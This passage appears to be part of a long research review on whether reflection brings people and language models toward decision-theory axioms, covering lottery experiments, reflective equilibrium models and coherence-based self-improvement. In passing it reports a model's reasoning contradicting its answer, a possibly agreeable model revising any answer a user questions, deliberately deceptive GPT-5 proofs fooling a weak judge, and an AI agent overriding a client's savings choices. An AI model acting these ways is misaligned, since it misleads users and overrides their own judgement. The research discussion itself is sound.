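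In the second stage, participants made 33 lottery choices, many taken from earlier studies because they tend to provoke violations. Accepting an axiom had no detectable effect on whether participants obeyed it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't.

In the last stage, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had accepted and her own choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

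| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
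| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the few remaining cases, people did both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards, because people gave up the choice far more often than the axiom. With the reversed rules, they more often gave up the rule.

The share of conflicts that people resolved differed greatly between axioms. They left almost half of the conflicts over independence unresolved, even though they had the rule and their choices side by side. Fatigue may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version of the experiment that charged $1 for choosing without the rule, people left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 65 percent at their last.

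The case for independence looks even weaker in a follow-up with 500 people online. Three quarters of them accepted independence, and one quarter accepted its reverse. When their choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices to fit it 31 percent of the time, and they did the same for the reversed rule equally often. Their willingness to change choices to fit a rule is therefore weak evidence of the merits of independence.

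The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the principle in 17 percent, while those with above-average scores were about evenly divided (27 and 30 percent). This is the opposite of what one would expect if reflection led people to Savage's correction, although it is only a correlation and the test is a rough measure of reflection.

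### Hearing the case for breaking the rule

The economists Humphrey and Kruse reused Slovic and Tversky's method with 147 people and real payments. Before choosing again, participants who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it.

Sixty people broke Savage's principle before reading an argument and 61 broke it afterwards, but many of them were different people. Of the 60 original violators, 32 (53 percent) switched to obeying it, which is close to the 47 percent of conflicts in which Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices. Of the 87 people who had obeyed the principle, 33 began breaking it. The violations were at first split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its opposite, which no one has a good argument for, and afterwards 50 of the 61 followed the Allais pattern.

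Both arguments persuaded people, but Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw only one like Savage's. Their design gave people who obeyed an axiom no reason to reconsider, so it could detect regret about violating an axiom but not regret about obeying one.

Herweg and colleagues tried to remove this asymmetry while keeping the three stages. They tested four of the axioms in Bonn, leaving out independence and irrelevant alternatives. They dropped the reversed rules, which might make the real ones look good by contrast, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of decision rules. Everyone reviewed all her choices for an axiom together, whether or not she had accepted or broken it. They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms, such as this pair:

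| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

X is the better choice by stochastic dominance. Both lotteries have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, but X has a 62 percent chance of paying at least €9 and Y only 58 percent. Yet someone who chooses X gets nothing if the outcome is in the last column, and knows that Y would have paid her €30. She might choose Y to avoid that regret.

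Acceptance was lower and more varied than in Ohio, at 83 percent for stochastic dominance, 68 percent for transitivity, 54 percent for consistency and 40 percent for branch independence. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70 percent of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional, except for stochastic dominance, where mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

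### Why the designs disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers count. Suppose ten people break an axiom, and six of them had accepted it. Faced with the conflict, three of the six change their choices, one drops the axiom, and two change neither. The four who never accepted the axiom keep their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck would count only the six, and would find three mistaken choices and one mistaken acceptance. Herweg and colleagues would count all ten, and would find three mistakes and five intentional violations.

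The real data show the same pattern. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had not accepted an axiom at the start, the share of clear-cut violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity and from 91 to 63 percent for branch independence.

Neither way of counting is quite right. Leaving out people who never accepted an axiom removes those most likely to reject it on principle. But people can decline to have a rule determine their choices without rejecting the rule. Someone may agree with transitivity, expect to follow it unaided and like making her own decisions. If she then breaks it without noticing, even on review, she counts as an intentional violator under Herweg and colleagues' classification.

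The designs also differ in what they show participants. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw each axiom as a pattern of coloured circles, with no sums of money and no indication of why anyone might break it. When a choice later conflicted with an axiom they had already accepted, the choice looked like the deviation. Humphrey and Kruse's participants started from a concrete choice and read about what mattered in it, such as the value of a guaranteed prize. A person can sincerely accept an abstract rule and still sincerely make an exception when she sees what it requires in a concrete case.

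Herweg and colleagues tested one part of this explanation by showing another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which lists each lottery's payoffs without showing what the other would have paid on the same draw. The intentional share hardly changed for branch independence (87 percent, compared with 91), so making possible regret visible on the screen doesn't account for the result. But the format did affect how often people broke stochastic dominance. About half of the people in the original groups broke it at least once, and nobody did in the plainer format, where the better lottery was easy to spot.

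Before anyone had seen a lottery, 82 percent of participants in Ohio accepted branch independence, compared with 40 percent in Bonn. This suggests that how the axiom is framed matters more than how the lotteries are displayed. But Herweg and colleagues changed several things about the first stage at once, including the wording and the diagrams, so it isn't clear which change lowered acceptance.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. For transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, people were reliably more willing to change a choice to fit the axiom than to fit its reverse. For the other four axioms, the difference was not statistically significant. The result for consistency means little, because only 5 percent of participants had accepted the reversed rule, which left almost no data for the comparison.

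They then ran a preregistered online replication on the irrelevant-alternatives axiom with 451 people, and the pattern held but was much weaker. On average, participants corrected 21 percent of their violations of the axiom and 7 percent of their violations of the reversed axiom. In the original laboratory data, the average for the axiom was 71 percent. Just over half of the online participants accepted the reversed axiom, so many of them probably didn't understand what they were accepting.

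Bayle and colleagues suggest that people reject independence on principle, but also that they may not notice when they break it, because it involves mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. Both kinds of people are rational by Gilboa's definition, but only those who understand the axiom and still reject it are evidence against it. One could separate the two groups by asking participants to predict which option the axiom requires in a new case before asking whether they want to follow it.

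### Axiom tests on language models

Letting a language model write a reasoning trace is the nearest equivalent to giving a person time to reconsider. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without such traces on four axioms.

To test completeness, each model answered every question twice with the options in opposite orders, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model failed if its answer depended on the order or if it called the options incomparable. For transitivity, the models compared three options in pairs, some about money and some about moral matters such as lying to save a life. For continuity, they chose between a certain $20 and a gamble between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 raised from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched to the gamble once and never switched back. The independence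 test checked whether mixing a third lottery into both options reversed a model's preference.

Across model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. This is good evidence that reasoning makes answers steadier, but much weaker evidence that it leads a model to accept expected utility, because the prompts in the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction competently will pass whether or not it has stable preferences of its own.

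The published example of the independence test is also too easy to distinguish the rival theories. One option offers a 67 percent chance of $30 and the other a 67 percent chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. Anyone who prefers more money will choose the $30 option, including someone who gives the usual answers to the Allais problem. The Allais lotteries would be a harder test, as long as the prompt did not tell the model what to maximise.

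The traces show that a model's reasoning can be only loosely related to its answer. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote at length about whether an AI can receive money at all. It concluded that "Indifferent" was the correct response, then answered $30. That answer counts in favour of the model's consistency, even though its written reasoning supported a different one.

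Reasoning can also make a model more consistent with a bad premise. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to act as if it felt fear, the reasoning model turned down almost every gamble, however favourable the odds. They report that reasoning generally made models more responsive to such prompts. The model was deliberating quite coherently about how a frightened person would choose.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity with prompts that supplied no goal. They described violations of seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and asked five models which of two violations was worse. They compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gives 12 complete sets of comparisons for each model and 60 in all. They recorded each model's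 probability of beginning its response with "1" or "2", rather than sampling answers.

A model that ranks the principles but sometimes answers inconsistently should still favour the worse violation in most pairs. Wasson and colleagues therefore tested whether a single ranking matched the more probable answer in every pair, and it did in 36 of the 60 sets. When they required that answer to have a probability of at least 90 percent in each pair, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. In a further test, 13 sets were compatible with the model drawing at random from several transitive rankings.

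In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which violation came first changed the ranking or whether there was a ranking. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but second from the bottom when the researchers reversed the order.

Averaging made most of this disappear. After the researchers pooled each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model compares violations P, Q and R in two sets:

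| | P worse than Q | Q worse than R | P worse than R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 60% |

The majority answers in each set form a cycle, but the averages give the ranking P, Q, R, which the model never used. Pooling is also risky in studies of people, as Bayle and colleagues found when they separated Nielsen and Rehbeck's six axioms.

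Wasson and colleagues ran all five models with reasoning switched off, because their method needs the probabilities before any reasoning trace begins. Their results therefore describe what a model does before it reflects, much as the second-stage lottery choices in the human experiments do for people. They leave open how deliberation affects moral rankings.

### Taking a model through all three stages

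Neither study asks a model which axioms it accepts or confronts it with its own violations. An experiment that did both would need several controls that matter less in experiments with people.

The most obvious problem is that a model that endorses independence and then amends its answers may be reciting its training text, which includes the Allais choices, Savage's correction and the textbook case for independence. To test for this, researchers could use new amounts of money and new settings, leave the axioms unnamed and include reversed rules. They could also give half the runs an equally good argument for breaking the axiom, as Humphrey and Kruse did. If the model accepts whichever argument it read last, it has no settled view of the axiom.

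Accepting a rule must also have consequences. People in these experiments could lose money by accepting a bad rule, but a model loses nothing when the payoff is hypothetical. One could give the model a task with a measurable goal, let it decide whether the rule should make some of the later choices, and then make that decision binding.

Random variation is easy to mistake for reflection. A model that picks the safe option in 70 percent of runs will give different answers in 42 percent of pairs of runs by chance alone. The researchers would have to repeat the same questions without mentioning a conflict, and count only revisions beyond that baseline. They should also ask the model to review choices that already fit the rule, because a model trained to be agreeable may change any answer that a user appears to question.

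A final check would be to give the model new lotteries later, without reminding it of the rule. Savage thought he had learned something about his preferences that would apply to similar choices. If the model returns to the Allais pattern in a fresh conversation, it corrected its earlier answer without changing how it tends to choose. The human studies ended at the revision, so this check would be worth running on people as well.

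### From consistency to a common standard

The argument from these experiments to a shared standard has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reflection brings people's choices closer to the axioms.
2. Reflection does the same for machines.
3. Both change because they see merit in the axioms.
4. What a chooser accepts on reflection is the right standard for that chooser.
5. So the axioms are the right standard for people and machines.

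The claim about people is plausible for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, but doubtful for independence. In Humphrey and Kruse's study, participants' choices were no closer to the sure-thing principle overall after reflection. This matters because independence separates expected utility from most of its rivals. A common standard without it would still rule out money pumps but would permit the Allais choices.

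The evidence is that reasoning makes machines more consistent when the goal is clear or the question is simple, as one would expect from more computation. We don't yet know whether a model left to form its own view would move towards independence or away from it.

It is harder to establish that someone sees merit in an axiom than that they changed an answer. The online participants who changed their choices to fit a reversed rule were presumably complying or confused. A model may also change its answer because its developer trained it to be consistent or to sound like an economist. People learn principles from others too, but a student can reject Savage's argument, as many did in the experiments, whereas a developer can keep training a model until it agrees.

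Gilboa's definition links acceptance to rationality. It is appealing for people because it relies on their own judgement and requires the theorist to explain an axiom well enough to persuade them. It also gives different answers for different people, so it can't provide a single standard unless nearly everyone reaches the same view. The 1987 paper *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* suggests a further reason why they may not. It recasts the dispute between Savage and Allais as one about transitivity and the reduction principle, which holds that only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter to a preference. Someone who chooses Lottery Y to avoid regret rejects that principle because she cares what the other lottery would have paid on the same draw, and she may have thought about it as hard as Savage did.

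When a machine acts on someone's behalf, whether the machine itself accepts a principle seems irrelevant. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a retirement adviser could improve a client's savings by enforcing expected utility, and the same question arises for an AI agent that manages her money. Suppose the client chooses A and D. If she accepts the sure-thing principle, the agent can help by showing her that her choices violate it, but she still has to say whether she would rather switch to B or to C, which involve different amounts of risk. If she understands the principle and rejects it, an agent that corrects her choices anyway is imposing its own standard on her savings.

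## Judgements that survive argument

Each of Humphrey and Kruse's participants read either Savage's argument or Allais's, so nobody knows what they would have chosen after reading both and the best replies to each. Savage's argument changed what many people preferred without giving them any new information about the lotteries. Expected utility theory does not represent arguments, so some philosophers and decision theorists have built models that include reasons and arguments as well as preferences.

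### Preferences that follow reasons

In standard decision theory, learning something can change which option a person prefers, but only by changing her credences about what the options will lead to. Her preferences between fully described outcomes stay fixed. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, drop this assumption. In their theory, a motivating reason is a proposition, such as "this job is near home", that can affect a person's preference for the options it is true of. A weighing relation ranks combinations of these reasons. She prefers option x to option y exactly when the motivating reasons true of x rank above those true of y.

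Suppose someone with two job offers cares only about distance and pay, and ranks "near home" above "well paid", so she prefers the nearer job. A friend then reminds her that the better-paid job involves teaching, which she knew but hadn't thought about. Once teaching motivates her, she compares "near home" with "well paid and involves teaching", and if she ranks the second higher, her preference reverses. Her credences and her weighing relation have not changed.

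Because the theory holds the weighing relation fixed, she must be indifferent between two jobs that share all the reasons that motivate her, and a new reason that is true of neither job can't change her preference. The theory rules out less if reasons can depend on the situation, as they can in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016). Realistic reasons often do depend on it. In Schwarz's example, someone deciding whether to take a biscuit may care whether taking it would be polite, although politeness isn't a property of the biscuit. A modeller who adds such reasons after seeing the choices can explain almost any reversal.

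### Arguments and perspectives

Someone might give up a reason that motivates them after hearing a good objection. Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, model the objections too. They write for decision analysts, who advise clients on hard choices, and want the advice to rest on what the client herself would accept after considering every relevant argument.

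The framework starts with a topic, which is a set of propositions an agent wants to make up her mind about, and the set of all arguments that bear on the topic. An argument supports a proposition when she thinks she should accept the proposition if the argument holds. One argument trumps another when she thinks it makes the other ineffective.

She may change her mind about what trumps what, so Cailloux and Meinard introduce perspectives. A perspective comprises everything that determines how she would react to arguments at a given moment, including her mood and the arguments she already has in mind. This gives two relations:

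s₂ ▷∃ s₁: s₂ trumps s₁ in some perspective

s₂ ▷∀ s₁: s₂ trumps s₁ in every perspective

An argument is decisive if no argument trumps it in any perspective. A proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it. It is untenable if, for every argument supporting it, some decisive argument trumps that argument in every perspective. A person's deliberated judgement is the set of justifiable propositions in the topic.

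All of this depends on her own standards, since one argument trumps another only if she thinks so. But she may currently reject part of her deliberated judgement because she hasn't yet heard the decisive argument for it.

Suppose the woman with two job offers wants to rank them, and three arguments are available:

| Name | Argument |
|---|---|
| Count | The nearer job is better on distance, hours and colleagues, and worse only on pay, so it should rank higher. |
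| Objection | The criteria shouldn't count equally, because pay matters more to you than the others. |
| Reply | Even if pay counts double, the nearer job wins by three to two. |

She thinks that the objection trumps the count and that the reply trumps the objection, so the reply reinstates the count. The count alone isn't decisive, because the objection trumps it, but she can build the reply into it: "The nearer job is better on three criteria out of four, and it still wins if pay counts double." If nothing trumps this combined argument in any perspective, it is decisive, and ranking the nearer job higher is part of her deliberated judgement.

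A fourth argument could change that. If her rent is about to rise, someone might argue that pay should count four times as much as anything else. The better-paid job would then win by four to three. If she would accept this argument in even one perspective, the combined argument is not decisive.

### Testing a model without knowing every argument

An analyst can ask the person whether the reply trumps the objection, but she answers from her current perspective. If she says yes, the analyst learns that this holds in at least one perspective, but not that it holds in all of them. The analyst also knows only some of the arguments.

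Cailloux and Meinard's solution is a test that uses only answers she can give. The analyst writes down a model of her judgement, which specifies the propositions she would accept, the arguments for them and the replies to objections. The model passes if it meets three conditions:

1. She agrees that the model's arguments support the propositions it attributes to her.
2. Whenever a counter-argument trumps one of those arguments, the model contains a reply that she agrees trumps the counter-argument.
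3. For every argument in favour of a proposition the model leaves out, the model contains a counter-argument that she agrees trumps it.

They prove that any model that passes matches her deliberated judgement exactly, provided that she and the arguments meet four further conditions. First, no argument can have infinitely many counter-arguments. Second, there can be no endless chain or circle of arguments that trump one another. Third, it must always be possible to build a decisive reply into the argument it defends. The fourth condition, answerability, covers changes of mind. If she thinks in some perspectives but not in others that a reply trumps an objection, a further argument, such as the one about her rent, must trump the reply, so a change of mind caused only by a bad mood would violate the condition.

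Cailloux and Meinard admit that these conditions are unrealistic for the set of all possible arguments, since any slight rewording of an objection is another objection. A second theorem applies weaker versions of them to a smaller set of clear arguments that covers the topic. A set covers the topic if every argument outside it either is trumped by an argument in the set or adds nothing to what arguments in the set already do. In both cases, the arguments in the set must be ones that no decisive argument in the set trumps. The analyst then only has to test the model against counter-arguments in the set.

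Nobody can confirm that a set of arguments covers the topic by listing every argument outside it. But a critic who thinks the analyst has missed an argument can ask the client about it, so the claim of coverage can be refuted much as a scientific hypothesis can. Cailloux and Meinard offer no experiments and acknowledge that the framework needs them.

### Adjusting principles to judgements

In deliberated judgement, arguments do all the work. An older idea is that people should adjust their general principles and their particular judgements until they fit together. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed this as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls, who applied it to justice, named the result reflective equilibrium, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*

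Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turn the idea into a model that a computer can run. The chooser has a set of commitments, C, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, T, which is a consistent set of principles. An achievement function scores the two together, given her initial commitments C₀:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · account(C, T) + α_S · systematicity(T) + α_F · faithfulness(C | C₀)

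The three weights add up to 1. Account is high when the principles imply her commitments and little else. Systematicity is high when few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness falls when she abandons or reverses a commitment she started with, but not when she adds new ones.

One of their examples uses abstract sentences that fit this case. A woman starts with five judgements about what she should do, and considers the principles "always be honest" and "always be kind".

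| Initial judgement | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all her income | Implies it | No view |
| Tell a friend his novel is dull | Implies it | Denies it |
| Congratulate a colleague on a good talk | Implies it | Implies it |
| Praise a host's burnt soup | Denies it | Implies it |
| Visit a lonely neighbour | No view | Implies it |

She then alternates between choosing the theory that scores best given her commitments and choosing the commitments that score best given her theory. With the paper's weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, one run goes as follows:

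| Step | Principles | Initial judgements she still holds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose principles | Kindness, declaring income | All five | 0.970 |
| Revise judgements | Kindness, declaring income | All except the novel | 0.987 |
| Revise principles | Kindness | All except the novel | 0.991 |
| Revise judgements | Kindness | Talk, soup, neighbour | 0.992 |

She stops because no further change improves the score. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many states. The process doesn't always reach the highest possible score, though it did in 95 percent of 500 runs from random starting commitments.

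The woman no longer has any view on declaring her income, because kindness doesn't imply one. This odd result depends on the weights. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.15 and systematicity 0.50, she would keep the judgement. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran large simulations of this model and three variants. They found that the models' behaviour depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences that no general verdict was possible. To predict where someone's reflection will lead, an analyst must therefore first estimate that person's weights from other cases.

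### Coherence in language models

Some methods improve a language model's answers without showing it any new correct answers. In debate, for example, copies of a model argue for opposite sides and revise their arguments in response to each other. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain these methods as a search for answers that fit together. They place their work in the same tradition as Beisbart and colleagues' and propose it as a model of reflection in both people and AI.

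They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which they build up one answer at a time:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

P comes from a reference model, called the prior, usually a pretrained language model. In their example, the prior gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both the burger and the chips. It gives 0.175 to each of four other pairings, which combine mustard or another sauce on the burger with ketchup or another sauce on the chips. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on the burger (0.35 against 0.3), but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair because it is the most probable pairing.

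Comparing every possible set of answers is impractical, so the researchers use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. The model picks a question, answers it again in light of its current answers to all the others, and repeats. Debate is the case where the only two questions are why a claim is true and why it is false.

Their main theorem concerns learning from N correct answers while penalising sets of answers that the prior makes improbable. With probability 1 − δ,

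accuracy ≥ average accuracy under Q − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) + c · (H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ P))

Q is any distribution over sets of answers, H(Q) measures how spread out Q is, and c is a positive number that depends on N and δ. The prior P appears only in the last term, KL, which measures how poorly P approximates Q. If Q is the distribution that real answers come from, the prior that best approximates Q gives the strongest guarantee. A pretrained language model is probably the best approximation available.

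The theorem applies only when δ is very small, so it concerns the worst outcomes. Qiu and colleagues stress that a method with the best guaranteed minimum can still do worse than other methods in ordinary cases, and they didn't compare it with those methods.

One experiment applied the method to a small Llama model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent after 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. On 200 problems outside those sets, it rose from about 30 to 40 percent. Meta reports 44.4 percent for the same model under different conditions, so the method may have mostly brought out ability the model already had.

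In another experiment, a much weaker model judged mathematical solutions by GPT-5, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing. The judge gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each solution separately. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probabilities more than deceptive ones did, so a score based on coherence favoured the honest ones. However, GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, and a model trained to deceive might do it better.

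### Order, ties and persistence

Suppose the woman with two job offers always sides with the last argument she heard. If she hears the objection and then the reply, she says that the reply trumps the objection. In the reverse order, she says that the reply doesn't trump the objection, and that the objection trumps even the combined argument. An analyst who tried only the first order would get a model that passes the test, though the woman may have no deliberated judgement about the jobs. The theorem doesn't apply to her, because nothing trumps the reply and so answerability fails. The analyst can discover this only by trying both orders.

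In Beisbart and colleagues' model, all the sentences are present from the start, but we can add an order by letting a chooser settle her views on some cases before she meets the rest. If the woman with five judgements first considers only her income, the novel and the talk, she settles on honesty. She then meets the other two cases, and feels that she should praise the soup and visit the neighbour. If her settled views count as her initial commitments, staying with honesty scores 0.992 and switching to kindness scores 0.967. Had she started with the soup, the talk and the neighbour, she would have settled on kindness and stayed there. So two people with the same weights can consider the same five cases and end up with different principles.

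Qiu and colleagues assume that the order of the answers makes no difference. Their definition of coherence requires that P(a₁) · P(a₂ | a₁) equal P(a₂) · P(a₁ | a₂) for any two answers. They acknowledge that a language model reads its examples in sequence, so the equation holds only approximately, and nobody has proved how large the error can be. They add that Gibbs sampling can still be useful when the equation isn't exact.

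Even without order effects, reflection may have several possible end points. When the woman considers all five judgements together, honesty and kindness both lead to a final score of 0.992, and a random choice at the first step determines which she adopts. Cailloux and Meinard instead treat a tie as part of her deliberated judgement. For example, if two equally credible forecasts disagree about tomorrow's weather, "it will rain" and "it won't rain" can both be justifiable. This seems better for an adviser, who can tell the client that reflection leaves the matter open. The problem is worse in groups. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* that simulated communities rarely converged on a small number of equilibria, even though every member reached one.

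Starting points matter for the sauces too. If the prior gives zero probability to mixing mayonnaise with anything else, a chooser who starts with mustard and ketchup can't reach mayonnaise by changing one sauce at a time.

A chooser who yields to persistence is harder to model. Suppose the woman rejects the objection nine times and gives in the tenth time because she is tired. By Cailloux and Meinard's definition, the objection trumps her combined argument in some perspective, so that argument was never decisive. This definition is too strict, since enough pressure could leave almost anyone without a deliberated judgement. Cailloux and Meinard suggest that a client could agree beforehand not to let her mood change her answers, which excludes the tired perspective but relies on her keeping her word.

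Beisbart and colleagues' model can't represent repetition, because a sentence is either among an agent's commitments or not. Qiu and colleagues' formalism can, because it represents what a model has learned as a collection in which duplicates count. Ten copies of an argument could therefore have more influence than one. The extra influence is reasonable if ten people reached the conclusion independently, but a mistake if one person repeated it ten times.

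### Restarting the chooser

Cailloux and Meinard consider it unrealistic to observe a person in every perspective. An analyst can get much closer to this with a language model. If there are three arguments, they can come in six orders, and the analyst can save the conversation before the first argument and run each order a hundred times from that point. Repeating the same order shows how much the answer varies by chance, and comparing orders shows how much more it varies with the order. To test the effect of persistence, the analyst can compare ten repetitions of an objection with one objection followed by nine neutral messages. Ten arguments have more than three million possible orders, so the analyst would have to sample them.

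A person who has heard the arguments in one order already knows them when she hears them in another. Researchers can assign different people to different orders, but this doesn't show exactly how many people the order affects. Suppose 70 percent of one group prefer the nearer job after hearing the reply last, and 40 percent of a similar group prefer it after hearing the objection last. The order must matter to at least 30 percent of people, but it could matter to as many as 90 percent if it pushes people in opposite directions. For a model, the same percentages would show that its probability of preferring the nearer job is 30 percentage points lower when the objection comes last.

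Restarting a model doesn't settle which perspectives should count. There is probably a prompt that would make the model reject almost any argument, such as one telling it to play a stubborn character, so if every prompt counts as a perspective, hardly any argument is decisive. The analyst should choose the range of prompts before seeing the answers, just as an analyst with a human client should decide beforehand whether to count what the client says when exhausted.

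### Whose equilibrium has authority?

Some philosophers hold that reflective equilibrium justifies a person's moral views. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that similar methods could help justify the values developers give to language models. Developers already filter human judgements, write principles, look for cases where the two conflict and retrain the model. Brophy thinks this process itself provides some justification, beyond whatever the model's acceptable answers provide, if it checks for errors and allows any part to change.

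Brophy also describes where the comparison fails. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers to fit written principles, but the principles usually stay fixed. The designers do the reflecting, and a model's outputs are not beliefs. In Rawls's method, by contrast, the judgements are views that the deliberator actually holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. Qiu and colleagues' method doesn't include separate principles, an omission that Beisbart and colleagues criticise in earlier computer models of reflective equilibrium.

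Answers can also become more coherent while getting worse, so coherence alone is not a reason to defer to them. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The researchers say they chose the set-up that showed this most clearly, and they measured only style.

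A defender can reply that people have the same problem. Critics of reflective equilibrium have long complained that it may only make a person's prejudices consistent, and nobody chooses the upbringing that shaped their first judgements. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model enough knowledge to make most coherent falsehoods improbable. They concede that this works only if the true set of answers is more coherent than a typical set drawn from the prior.

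This is a good defence of coherence as evidence. If a machine's coherent answers prove accurate on questions that people can check, that is a reason to trust its coherent answers to similar questions that they can't. But a person's deliberated judgement also has authority over her own choices because she is the one who has to live with them. The woman choosing between two jobs may have less coherent views than the machine that advises her, but the choice is still hers. If the machine has a better case for the well-paid job, it can put that case to her as an argument, and she can decide whether it outweighs her own.

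## Knowing what one chose and why

An adviser who asks a client for her reasons assumes that she knows them. Cailloux and Meinard's test depends on the same assumption, since it relies on the client's reports of how she reacts to arguments. Such reports draw on three abilities. A woman who has accepted the job nearer home may remember which job she accepted, know what made her accept it, and be able to predict what she would have done if it had paid less. (This prediction avoids the dispute over act credences, because she is not deliberating about that choice now.) Each ability can fail without the others. She may remember her choice perfectly but be wrong about its cause, or forget the choice but infer it correctly because she knows how she decides.

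### Causes that people leave out

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts their best-known example, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences they thought they had seen, and nobody mentioned position.

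According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by relying on a general theory of why people choose that way. For example, they might say they preferred a pair of stockings for its softer fabric but not for its position on the right, because position isn't a plausible reason. Their explanations are therefore correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but this accuracy doesn't come from observing their own thinking.

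Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this evidence compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). Suppose 40 of 100 people take the rightmost pair, and only 25 would have done so if position made no difference. Position then changed the choices of at least 15 people, and since nobody mentioned it, some explanations must have left out a cause. But the other 25 may have been right that position didn't matter to them, and the data don't show who they were.

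Morris, Carlson and colleagues avoided the problem in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) by estimating what drove each person's choices separately. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted the person's choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Paid observers who tried to work out the weights from a full record of someone else's choices were less accurate than the choosers.

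40 percent of participants weighed all the attributes. The rest used shortcuts, such as basing the choice on a single attribute. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

These results are consistent with the stocking experiment. Size and traffic noise are the kind of noticeable, plausible causes that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to get right, and participants didn't have to report an influence as odd as position. The participants' advantage over observers is harder for Nisbett and Wilson to explain, but a person may know from years of experience that she hates noise without having noticed its effect on this decision.

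### Reasons for a choice never made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues tested both whether people remember what they chose and how they explain it. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, picked the more attractive face, and explained their choice while holding the photograph. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some gave reasons that were true only of the rejected face. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

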